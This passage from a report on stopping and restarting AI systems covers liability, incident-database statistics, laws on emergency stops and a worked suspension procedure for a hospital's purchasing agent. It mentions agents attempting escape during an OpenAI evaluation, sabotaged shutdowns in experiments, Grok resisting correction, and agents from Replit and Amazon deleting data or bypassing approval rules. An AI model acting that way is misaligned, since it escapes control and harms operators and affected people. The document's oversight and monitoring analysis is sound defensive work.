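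Developers can fairly reply that they don't choose what an agent may do. Nobody at the model company decided to let a purchasing agent spend without a nightly limit. If developers had to pay for every loss, operators would have less reason to set limits, and prices would rise for careful customers too. It is also hard to say when a general-purpose model is defective, since every model makes some mistakes. The problem is worse for developers that release their models' weights for anyone to download, because they can't monitor how people use the model and can't recall it.

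These are good arguments against making developers pay for everything, but they don't justify the current situation, where a developer may know about a fault and face little pressure to fix it. A better rule would let the affected person claim from the operator, who could then recover the money from the developer if the loss came from a fault that the developer knew about, or would have found with reasonable testing, and neither fixed nor disclosed. The EU's new product liability rules make developers liable in more cases, but not for commercial losses like the glove supplier's.

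A rule based on what the developer knew would need evidence that only the developer holds. Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers regularly publish "model deployment cards", which report how their models behave in real use, including attempts to escape and cheating. Such reports would help an operator prove that the developer knew about a fault. That would give the developer's lawyers a reason to advise against publishing them, so a liability law of this kind should make the reports compulsory.

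## How the cases compare, and what incident records add

The table compares the eight cases on the same questions. Three rows describe rules that don't yet fully apply. The EU AI Act's duties on operators of high-risk systems start in December 2027, most of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is not in force, and the AI AGENT Act is still a bill.

| Case | Trigger | Who may stop the system | Who investigates | Who permits a restart | Who answers |
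|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2026 breaches at OpenAI and AISI | Security alarms, judged by staff | The operator | The operator, and outsiders it invites | The operator; Anthropic for outside tests of its unreleased models | The organisations |
| Government power to stop a model (the June 2026 order) | A suspected national security risk | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary | The provider |
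| The EU AI Act | "Reason to consider" that there is a risk, or a serious incident | The operator or provider, then a public authority | The provider, then a public authority | The company, unless an authority has intervened | The operator or provider |
| The right to human review | The affected person's request; for platform workers, any suspension | A reviewer, who can reverse one decision | The company, or a data protection authority | The company | The company |
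| Algorithmic trading in the EU and Britain | Preset limits and alerts | The software itself, or designated staff | The firm and its regulator | A designated member of staff | The firm, and in Britain a senior manager |
| California's driverless taxis | A hazard, false safety information or another listed ground | The DMV | The DMV, using the company's data | The DMV | The company |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | A traffic infraction, a failed self-driving test or a breached requirement | The transport secretary | Officials, and inspectors who don't assign blame | The transport secretary | The self-driving entity, and a nominated individual for its safety information |
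| Linking agents to people (the AI AGENT Act) | Fraud, a security problem or the user's choice | The user, the platform or the FTC | The platform and the FTC | The platform, subject to appeal to the FTC | The registered provider |

Only the trading rules stop a system at a preset number without waiting for a person. In most of the other cases, somebody has to judge whether a risk is serious enough, which takes longer and leaves room to explain away warning signs. Operators outside trading also have to find their own measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a person monitoring a system needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from an unusual one. A purchasing agent's total spending for the night can do that, but a hacking alarm can't during a test of hacking ability, because the test itself is expected to trigger it.

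Whoever stops the system usually also decides when it may run again. If that is the operator, it loses money or test results while the system is off. California's DMV, Britain's transport secretary and the US Commerce Secretary make the decision instead of the company. But none of the eight arrangements specifies how much evidence a restart needs, so an official could allow one too early, or refuse it for years, without clearly breaking a rule.

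A company is accountable in every row. Only British law adds an individual whom the regulator can identify beforehand, and outside finance that person would be accountable only for safety information. The right to human review is the only arrangement that lets affected people ask a company to have a person reconsider a decision. The AI Act entitles some of them to have the operator explain the system's role in a decision. It also lets people complain to a public authority, but Perez points out that the authority only has to take the complaint into account.

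### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

These eight cases are well known because somebody intervened or a lawmaker took an interest, so they can't show how often people stop an AI system that is doing harm. Perez tried to find out from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He took the records as they stood in May 2026, set aside 80 to develop his method, and had the other 1,400 coded. In 187 of those, AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213 incidents.

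Nothing interrupted the system in 972 of them, or 80 per cent. The other 241 stopped for these reasons:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or paused it | 76 |
| An administrative or executive order | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Built-in stops therefore account for only 13 per cent of the total. That is weak evidence against kill switches, because a built-in stop that works in time often leaves nothing to report. The same bias affects the 80 per cent, which is the share of publicly reported harms that nobody stopped. The share among all AI failures could be quite different. The database includes near misses but doesn't label them, so Perez couldn't count them.

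What counts as a stop also matters. Perez includes Uber's suspension of its road tests after the Tempe crash. He excludes a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots a few days after one hit a small child, because the harm was already over. The harm was over in Tempe too, so it isn't obvious why he treats the two cases differently.

### Two language models as coders

Perez had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify every incident from the database's summary and up to eight reports, without seeing each other's answers. They agreed 91 per cent of the time on whether AI was central to the harm. Among the incidents he kept, they agreed about 80 per cent of the time on what had stopped the system, and about 60 per cent of the time on whether a stop would have been feasible.

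Some of that agreement is due to chance, since two coders who both answer "no stop" most of the time will often match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The scores were low, at 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32, although kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category.

Perez settled the disagreements by a procedure he had registered in advance. He decided many of the hard cases himself, applied fixed rules to others, and resolved the rest against his own argument. Resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the share of incidents with no stop to about 86 per cent. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, the share was 83 per cent. The finding that most reported harms were not stopped therefore looks reliable.

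The findings on feasibility are less reliable because the models so often coded it differently. The models can also agree on a wrong code. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which they had agreed and changed his coding of five.

### Missing authority or missing technology

A stop was possible in principle in all 1,213 incidents. Of the 972 that nobody stopped, 340 had a stop available that no one used. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. Perez attributed 506 of these to missing legal authority, meaning that someone could have switched the system off but nobody had the power to make them, and 126 to missing technology. His example of a legal gap is COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts kept using it for years after researchers had documented its errors and racial skew.

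The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, reasoning that victims mainly lack a takedown duty and a remedy that works across borders. But the gap could also be called technical, because nobody can reliably screen such content before it spreads.

Perez tests the rule by reversing the 78 cases in which it settled a disagreement between the models. If those were technical gaps, the legal share would fall from 80 to 68 per cent. This test is too mild, because the models also used the rule in cases where they agreed, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 cases classed as legal gaps. If all 249 were technical gaps, authority would be the missing element in only 257 of 632 cases, or 41 per cent, and the main finding would reverse. Excluding them gives 257 of 383, or 67 per cent.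 That figure is more useful for studying agents, because a deepfake that is already circulating has little in common with an agent that is still running.

The missing element also varied with the type of harm. It was authority in 92 per cent of the economic cases but only 20 per cent of the physical ones. Perez hadn't planned this breakdown and calls it exploratory.

### What the agentic incidents can support

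Perez's definition of an agentic system includes driverless cars and patrol robots, and 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that meets it. Someone or something stopped the system in 32 per cent of these incidents, compared with 18 per cent of those involving non-agentic systems.

Among the agentic incidents where a stop was possible but absent, technology was missing in 30 of 35, the opposite of the overall pattern. Even if the 35 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 70 to 94 per cent. A bigger problem is that only 6 of the 30 incidents involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and one involved another kind of system. The incidents are reasonable evidence that cars and robots often lack an adequate stop, but six are too few to support any general claim about agents that write code or make purchases.

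The 35 also leave out a larger group. Perez's totals imply that nobody stopped 82 of the agentic systems, and that in 47 of those cases a stop was available but went unused. OpenAI failed in the same way on 27 June, when it decided to let its evaluation run. Perez recommends that the law require whoever controls part of an agentic system to maintain a working stop. That seems right, but by his figures it would have made no difference in more than half of the agentic incidents that nobody stopped. Those incidents needed a clearer trigger for using the stop, or a person whose job was to act on it.

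Perez thought only two of the 1,213 incidents resembled a system resisting a stop. In 2022 a Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept returning to a political topic after its operators' first attempt to correct it. Both are much weaker examples of resistance than the sabotaged shutdowns that researchers have produced in experiments.

Perez's records end in May 2026, just before the breaches at OpenAI and AISI, and the numbers are changing quickly. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving agents, 63 from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Coding agents are the largest group, with 67 of the 199 incidents. A repeat of Perez's study in a year or two could include enough software agents to determine what those agents lack.

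### Forty instruments, seven binding stops

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU Act, the older Korean law and the Vietnamese law provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The requirements in the other four apply to a service, a particular use or a flow of content. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's labelling of AI content.

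In their published safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they will hold back development or release in some circumstances. None of the policies covers stopping a model that is already in use.

Seven out of forty slightly understates how often the law provides for a stop. Thirteen of the forty are closely similar American state laws on companion chatbots. Perez also left out rules for activities that existed before AI, such as vehicle codes, so his count omits California's power to suspend a driverless taxi, one of the strongest powers in the table above. His survey is good evidence that lawmakers seldom include a stop when they write laws specifically about AI.

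Several companies may have to act to stop an agent completely, because it may run on one firm's server, call a model on another's and use a third's tools. None of the forty instruments provides for stopping an agent in several places at once, and none in force covers the servers, chips or power supply.

The instruments are weakest on restart. None fully specifies what the operator must preserve during a stop, who may authorize a restart, or on what evidence. Perez contrasts this with aviation. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, before investigators had established the cause. The order set no date for the aircraft's return. The FAA lifted the order in November 2020, once it had listed the corrections that every aircraft needed "before further flight".

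Aviation has an advantage here, because a regulator can inspect each aircraft for a specified repair. A retrained language model has no equivalent part to check, so its operator would have to rely on tests of how it behaves. Perez's proposal allows for this by having an emergency order specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the operator has met them. The order would also state its reasons and expire after a short period unless officials showed that it was still necessary.

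### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The developer, provider or user must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Because every agency head has this power, no particular agency has the job of being ready to use it. Korea's newer AI Framework Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. That act mentions emergency shutdown only in a clause about research funding.

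Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibilities more clearly than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Operators and users must record and report what happened. A state agency can require a suspension, a recall or a reassessment. The reassessment could serve as a test before the system restarts, although this isn't written in the law.

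China's 2023 measures on generative AI are mainly about controlling information. Providers must stop generating and transmitting illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. Measures on human-like chatbots, which took effect in July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Few of the forty instruments require keeping such records, which anyone later deciding whether to restart the service would need.

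### Human involvement in other incident studies

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the SEC filings of the companies involved. Half the incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not disclose before or after the incident. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7 per cent. US rules require them to disclose what matters to investors, and harm to other people often doesn't affect the share price.

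Companies that only supplied the system had disclosed the risk beforehand in 58 per cent of incidents, compared with 24 per cent for companies that only operated it. This may be because operators know less about what can go wrong. If so, laws that rely on the operator to notice a danger and suspend the system may not work well.

The study provides less information about human involvement. It attributes 472 of the incidents to the way people used or encountered the system, and 58 per cent of those involved an undisclosed risk, compared with 44 per cent of incidents caused by the system's own output or behaviour. The first category covers problems such as deception and over-reliance, and doesn't show whether anybody was supervising. The study also labels each incident by whether a person approved, monitored or could have stopped the system's action, but its results concern disclosure and include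 no totals for that label.

The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Perez on how often people stop AI systems. Both datasets depend on what journalists report, and they overlap because both draw on the AI Incident Database. Allmendinger and colleagues cover only companies that file with the SEC, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

A third study, *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the question by looking at what people could do when an agent failed. It examined 695 incidents from the same database and a second one. All twelve kinds of failure it found occurred both when a user took part in every step and when the agent worked alone. More autonomy changed the form of the failures. They could affect people who had never used the agent or be impossible to undo, and supervision sometimes lapsed while the agent still seemed to be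 working well.

Two of their examples show that a nominal safeguard may achieve little. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes, and the customer found out afterwards. An Amazon agent called Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights and bypassed the rule that two people must approve such changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

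Wang and colleagues conclude that a person's ability to stop an agent depends on both the model and how the operator has set up the agent. This fits Perez's finding that an available stop often goes unused, but the numbers aren't comparable because some of Wang's 695 incidents involve chatbots that Perez wouldn't call agentic. Wang and colleagues also found that incident reports rarely record whether an agent needed approval or was running in the background, so nobody can calculate from these databases how often a human reviewer was present when something went wrong.

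Compulsory reporting won't fill that gap by itself. California, New York and the EU have passed laws requiring incident reports, but Perez notes that none provides for publishing the individual reports. Regulators could remove the confidential details and still publish when someone first noticed the problem, who had the power to stop the system, how long they took and what evidence supported the restart.

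## A review and suspension procedure for one agent, worked through

Perez found no AI governance instrument that fully specifies how a suspended system may resume, so an operator has to write much of the procedure itself. The procedure below is for a fictional hospital whose agent orders supplies. Its figures and time limits are assumptions, and a real hospital would have to set its own.

Singapore's IMDA framework and the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) support most of the steps. Six security agencies from five countries wrote the second document together, and CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies, announced it on 1 May.

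### What the agent may do

The agent reads stock records, compares prices and orders consumables such as gloves, dressings and syringes from approved suppliers. It can spend up to £2,000 on an order and £15,000 a day without approval. For medicines, it only drafts orders, and a pharmacist decides whether to send them. It cannot add a supplier or change a supplier's bank details.

The two sets of guidance disagree about whether this is acceptable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would probably rule out medicines. IMDA accepts agents in higher-stakes work if a person approves the important steps. Letting the agent draft medicine orders is a defensible compromise, as long as the pharmacist checks each draft against stock figures that don't come from the agent. It is also hard to tell in advance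 which tasks are low-risk, because a routine task like ordering syringes becomes critical if the hospital runs out.

The ban on changing bank details guards against an attack like one the allied agencies describe. In their scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's privileges. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The hospital's purchasing software enforces the ban, so an attacker who controls the agent still can't redirect payments.

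The hospital also needs a list of everything the agent can affect. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes the provider's basic compliance task as making an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons. The hospital should keep its own copy so that staff can see whom to call when something goes wrong.

### Who holds each power

| Duty | Holder | Deputy |
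|---|---|---|
| Set limits, permissions and triggers | Director of supplies, with the chief pharmacist for medicines | Deputy director of supplies |
| Pause the agent | Any ward manager, pharmacist or buyer on duty, and the purchasing software | None needed |
| Answer alerts | On-call buyer | Second on-call buyer |
| Suspend the agent | Duty site manager, who runs the hospital out of hours | On-call executive |
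| Preserve records | Head of information security | On-call security engineer |
| Review the event | Head of risk | Head of risk at a neighbouring hospital |
| Permit a restart | Medical director | Chief nurse |
| Tell affected people | Patient liaison manager | Duty matron |

A working version would give names and telephone numbers for each shift. IMDA offers a sample division of duties by team, in which leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build and monitor the agent, security teams respond to incidents and users report faults. That is a sensible start, but the sample assigns duties to teams rather than to specific people who can be reached at night, and it doesn't assign the restart decision to anyone.

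Many people can pause the agent because a short pause does little damage. Fewer can suspend it, but one of them is always in the building. The director of supplies, who would be under pressure to refill the shelves, does not take part in the restart decision. The head of risk neither runs the agent nor sets its limits.

### How many alarms people can answer

Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, counting every record it reads, and one of them is harmful. A monitor checks them all and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, which produces about 100 false alarms a day. Reviewing these at ten minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, more than two full shifts. Even if the monitor never misses a harmful action, only about one alarm in 101 is real, and staff will soon expect every alarm to be false.

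The hospital can reduce the load by raising alarms only for actions that are costly or hard to reverse. Assume that 200 of the 10,000 actions are of this kind and that they include 70 per cent of the harmful ones. The hospital could also check each day's total order for each of its 300 main products. Assume that these totals reveal half of the remaining harmful actions.

| What the monitor checks | Checks a day | False alarms a day | Time they take | Harmful actions missed in a year |
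|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 10,000 | 100 | 16 h 40 min | 0 |
| Costly or irreversible actions | 200 | 2 | 20 min | About 110 |
| Costly or irreversible actions, and daily totals | 500 | 5 | 50 min | About 55 |

With the second option, roughly one alarm in four is real, so the person who answers has good reason to take each one seriously. However, this option misses about 110 harmful actions a year. Some will be series of small orders, which the daily totals can catch. Others will look cheap and reversible when the agent takes them. For example, a false stock figure does no harm until someone relies on it, and cancelling an order costs nothing but may leave a ward short of supplies.

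Random checks won't fill that gap. If a buyer samples 50 of the 9,800 unmonitored actions each day, the chance of picking the one harmful action is about 0.5 per cent. Sampling is much better at finding a recurring fault. If 5 per cent of those actions share the same error, a sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of including at least one.

The hospital could also make the monitor less sensitive. Herrmann notes that new systems for predicting equipment failures often raise many false alarms, and suggests testing a higher threshold on old cases to see whether it would still have caught the real faults. Before changing its triggers, the hospital can test the new ones on last year's orders in the same way.

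The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends monitoring all of an agent's operations, including its internal reasoning, while IMDA advises prioritizing high-risk activities. The hospital can largely satisfy both by recording everything but waking someone only for serious alerts. IMDA similarly suggests leaving minor alerts for a scheduled review and halting the agent for urgent ones until a person has reviewed them.

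### From the alert to the restart

| Step | What has to happen | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The purchasing software holds the action, pauses the agent and telephones the on-call buyer | At once |
| Pause | The buyer answers, then either explains the alert and releases the agent or calls the site manager, who can suspend it | 10 minutes to answer; 30 minutes from the alert to decide |
| Safe state | The agent loses its power to act, and buyers take over urgent orders | 15 minutes after suspension |
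| Records | The security engineer copies the evidence | 1 hour after suspension |
| Notification | Wards at risk of a shortage and suppliers with disputed orders hear first, then the provider, then any patients whose care changed | 1 hour, 4 hours and 24 hours after suspension |
| Review | The head of risk reports a preliminary finding, then a full one | 3 and 20 working days |
| Restart | The medical director decides in writing | 2 working days after the preliminary finding, then weekly while the suspension lasts |
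| Follow-up | The head of risk checks whether the repair works | 7 and 30 days after restart |

The purchasing software imposes the pause because an agent that stops itself may do so too late. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) discusses a test in May 2026 in which Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real organisations with a guessed password or exposed credentials. Google said the model stopped in all three cases, but by then it had access.

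Sources disagree about what should happen when nobody resolves a pause. In Herrmann's design, an intervention ends after a set time or event and the system resumes, so nobody can forget to switch it back on. That suits a parking car, but for an unexplained hospital order it is safer to keep the agent paused, so an unresolved pause becomes a suspension after 30 minutes. IMDA's recommendation to deny an agent's actions when its human supervisors are unreachable supports this choice.

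The safe state is harder to settle because two reasonable recommendations from the Australian Cyber Security Centre can conflict. It recommends that agents stop and call for a person when they are uncertain, but also that they keep working in part when some functions fail. An agent that keeps comparing prices does no harm, but one that drafts medicine orders from corrupted stock figures might.

At the hospital, a suspended agent can't place or cancel orders or write to suppliers. Deliveries that a buyer has confirmed still arrive, and buyers work from the ordinary stock system. The agent may keep drafting medicine orders only if the on-call pharmacist is satisfied that the fault doesn't affect the drafts. Nobody tries to repair the live system, because Knight Capital's engineers spread a fault to seven more servers by doing so.

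The security engineer copies the agent's instructions, the model's version number, the stock figures and supplier pages the agent read, and the purchasing software's log. The allied agencies recommend that agents be unable to write to their logs, and that no log be deleted without a person's approval. The engineer should also check that the agent's log and the purchasing software's log contain the same number of orders. After Anthropic's first search left out the sessions that contained a fourth incident, Raftari pointed out that an audit is only as credible as its coverage.

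A notice counts as delivered only when a named person confirms receipt, because emails can go unread. OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unopened for almost 36 hours. IMDA advises giving users a human to contact if an agent malfunctions. The hospital extends this to suppliers by printing the on-call buyer's number on every order, so a dispatcher who is puzzled by an order can call before shipping it.

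The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a review method called Causal Analysis using System Theory, in which the reviewer looks at how people, rules and software together allowed the event instead of searching for a single broken part. The hospital models the reviewer's independence on the EU's trading rules, under which the staff who control risk don't report to the trader.

The evidence required for a restart is the least developed part of the guidance. Raftari calls for agents to regain permission on the basis of evidence, and points out that OpenAI resumed its evaluations before anyone had connected the agents' message board with their repeated attempts to get out. Nobody has tested Raftari's full framework, but the OpenAI case strongly supports this part of it. The medical director therefore asks for an explanation that covers all the warning signs, a repair that works outside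 the model, and test results. The weekly decision prevents a suspension from continuing just because people forgot about it.

### One bad order

Each day the hospital uses 400 infusion sets, the tubes that carry fluid from a bag through a pump to the patient. On a Tuesday night it has 900 left, and another 1,200 are due on Wednesday from an order a buyer approved the week before.

At 1.52 a.m. the agent finds a cheaper make. It cancels the approved order, and a minute later it tries to buy 1,200 of the cheaper sets at £3.60 each. The total of £4,320 exceeds the agent's £2,000 limit, so the purchasing software holds the new order, pauses the agent and phones the on-call buyer. The cancellation has already gone through, because the director of supplies had classed cancellations as reversible.

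The buyer answers at 1.59. She can see that the make is different but doesn't know whether the sets fit the hospital's pumps, so she calls the site manager. He or she suspends the agent at 2.15, 22 minutes after the alert. By 2.30 the agent can no longer act, and the morning's confirmed deliveries are still on their way.

Suspending the agent does not restore the cancelled order. At 2.35 the buyer rings the supplier's night desk. The dispatcher hasn't yet released the stock and agrees to reinstate the delivery. If the supplier had already sold those sets to another hospital, the wards could have run out at about eight on Friday morning. The duty matron tells intensive care what happened and asks staff to report any unfamiliar sets. The security engineer finishes copying the records at 3.05, and the provider's on-call engineer confirms receipt of the hospital's notice at 5.30. No patient's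 care has changed, so there are no patients to tell, but the near miss still goes to review.

By Thursday the head of risk has found four causes, most of them outside the model's judgement. The supplier had labelled the cheaper sets "universal" in its catalogue, although they don't fit the hospital's pumps. Nobody had given the agent a list of compatible products. Its instructions were to look for savings, and this change would have saved £1,800. Finally, the agent needed a person's approval to place a large order but not to cancel one.

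The hospital makes two fixes to the purchasing software. The software now rejects any infusion set that isn't on a list approved by the hospital's equipment engineers, and a buyer must approve the cancellation of any order that a person has approved. IMDA prefers fixed controls like these to instructions telling the model how to behave. They are also much easier to test. The engineers can try all 37 infusion sets in the catalogue and check whether the software rejects the right ones, whereas testing an instruction to be careful might take thousands of trials.

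The head of risk also asks for a check of the 180 substitutions the agent made in the past year. Two more involved suction equipment parts that didn't fit, so the engineers extend the list.

On Monday the medical director lets the agent order paper towels, bin liners and other goods whose brand hardly matters. A week later it regains the rest of its ordering powers, but for 30 days a buyer must approve every substitution. The agent cancels about three approved orders a day, so at ten minutes each the new rule takes half an hour of a buyer's time daily. At the 30-day check, the head of risk looks at how quickly buyers respond and how often they overrule the agent, two measures that IMDA suggests for spotting careless approval.

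### Six hard cases

The alert may go unanswered. If the first buyer, the second buyer and the site manager each miss one call in ten, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss the same alert one time in a thousand. A telephone fault would stop the alert from reaching any of them, so the last alert should go to the hospital's staffed switchboard on a separate line. The operator can then send a porter to find the site manager. The agent stays paused throughout. Most orders can wait until morning, but the site manager has to deal with anything the hospital needs overnight.

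An impostor might try to stop the agent just before a holiday weekend. Since a copied display name can fool an agent, the hospital's agent has no say in whether a command is genuine. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends cryptographic signing for authorised commands, which for a suspension could work as follows:

1. The site manager presses "suspend" on a hospital telephone, which holds a secret key.
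2. The telephone signs a message containing the agent's identifier, the command, the time and a number that it will never use again.
3. The purchasing software checks the signature and confirms that the role sheet gives this person the power to suspend the agent tonight.
4. It rejects the message if it has seen the number before, so an attacker can't record an old command and send it again.
5. It cuts off the agent's access and records who gave the order.

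A signature proves which telephone sent the command, but a thief might have the telephone, or someone might have deceived the manager. The proof required should depend on how much damage a false command could do. A phone call from a supplier is enough to have one disputed order held. Staff need a hospital login to pause the agent, and a suspension needs a signature. A restart needs signatures from both the medical director and the head of risk, because a false restart could do the most damage. If the signing system fails, the switchboard calls the site manager back on the number in the role sheet, then has the purchasing account blocked by hand.

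Stopping the agent can delay urgent medicine. Suppose it is suspended at 4.30 p.m., when 14 drafted medicine orders are waiting and the wholesaler's deadline for evening delivery is 5 p.m. The fault may affect the drafts, so a pharmacist has to check the shelves and place each order by hand, which takes four minutes per order. One pharmacist can finish only seven in time, but two can finish all 14 in 28 minutes. The role sheet should therefore include a second pharmacist, and they should start with the medicines that will run out first. They also need to practise ordering by hand, because IMDA warns that people may forget how to do critical work themselves once agents have taken it over.

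A sub-agent may belong to another company. Suppose the hospital's agent asks a courier firm's agent to book refrigerated vans. Suspending the hospital's agent doesn't stop the courier's agent, which still has permission to make bookings. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that any unapproved delegation have an expiry time and a record of who granted it. If the courier's agent makes a booking every five minutes, a 30-minute permission limits it to about six more bookings.

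The contract should require the courier to have someone who answers within 15 minutes, can stop its agent and will preserve its records. IMDA advises settling such obligations with outside suppliers in advance. Even with these terms in place, the hospital shouldn't cancel every booking at once, since some vans may be carrying medicines it needs.

The provider may change the model while the agent is suspended. The head of risk then can't reproduce the event, and tests on the old model are little guide to the new one. IMDA lists model updates among the triggers for a change review and says material changes may need a full review. The hospital therefore approves a restart for only one version of the model, and the approval lapses if the version changes. Its contract requires two weeks' notice of an update and access to the old version for 90 days.

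The hospital also has to detect unannounced changes. The allied agencies recommend that agents prove cryptographically that they are running the expected code. That is practical for software on the hospital's own machines, but much harder for a model on another company's servers. Instead, the hospital could give the agent the same 100 past orders every morning and compare its answers. A sudden difference would be a reason to pause it, though similar answers wouldn't prove that the model was the same. The agencies also recommend going back to the old version when an agent becomes unpredictable, but that isn't always safe, because the update may have fixed a security hole.

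The last case is a site manager who presses "suspend" and finds that her account lacks permission. Perhaps the hospital updated the role sheet when she took the job but nobody updated the software. The on-call executive can suspend the agent instead, but a better safeguard is for the software to take its permissions directly from the role sheet. Everyone authorized to suspend the agent should also do so once every three months, at a quiet time, because only a real stop of the live agent shows that the power works. The allied agencies recommend testing incident response.

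A manager who has permission to suspend the agent may also be afraid to use it, especially if the director of supplies complains after every false alarm. The chief executive should put in writing that nobody will face discipline for suspending the agent in good faith, and the head of risk should examine alerts that didn't lead to a stop as well as those that did. The stop must also work without the provider's help. If only the provider can switch the agent off, the site manager can't carry out the duty the hospital's role sheet gives her.
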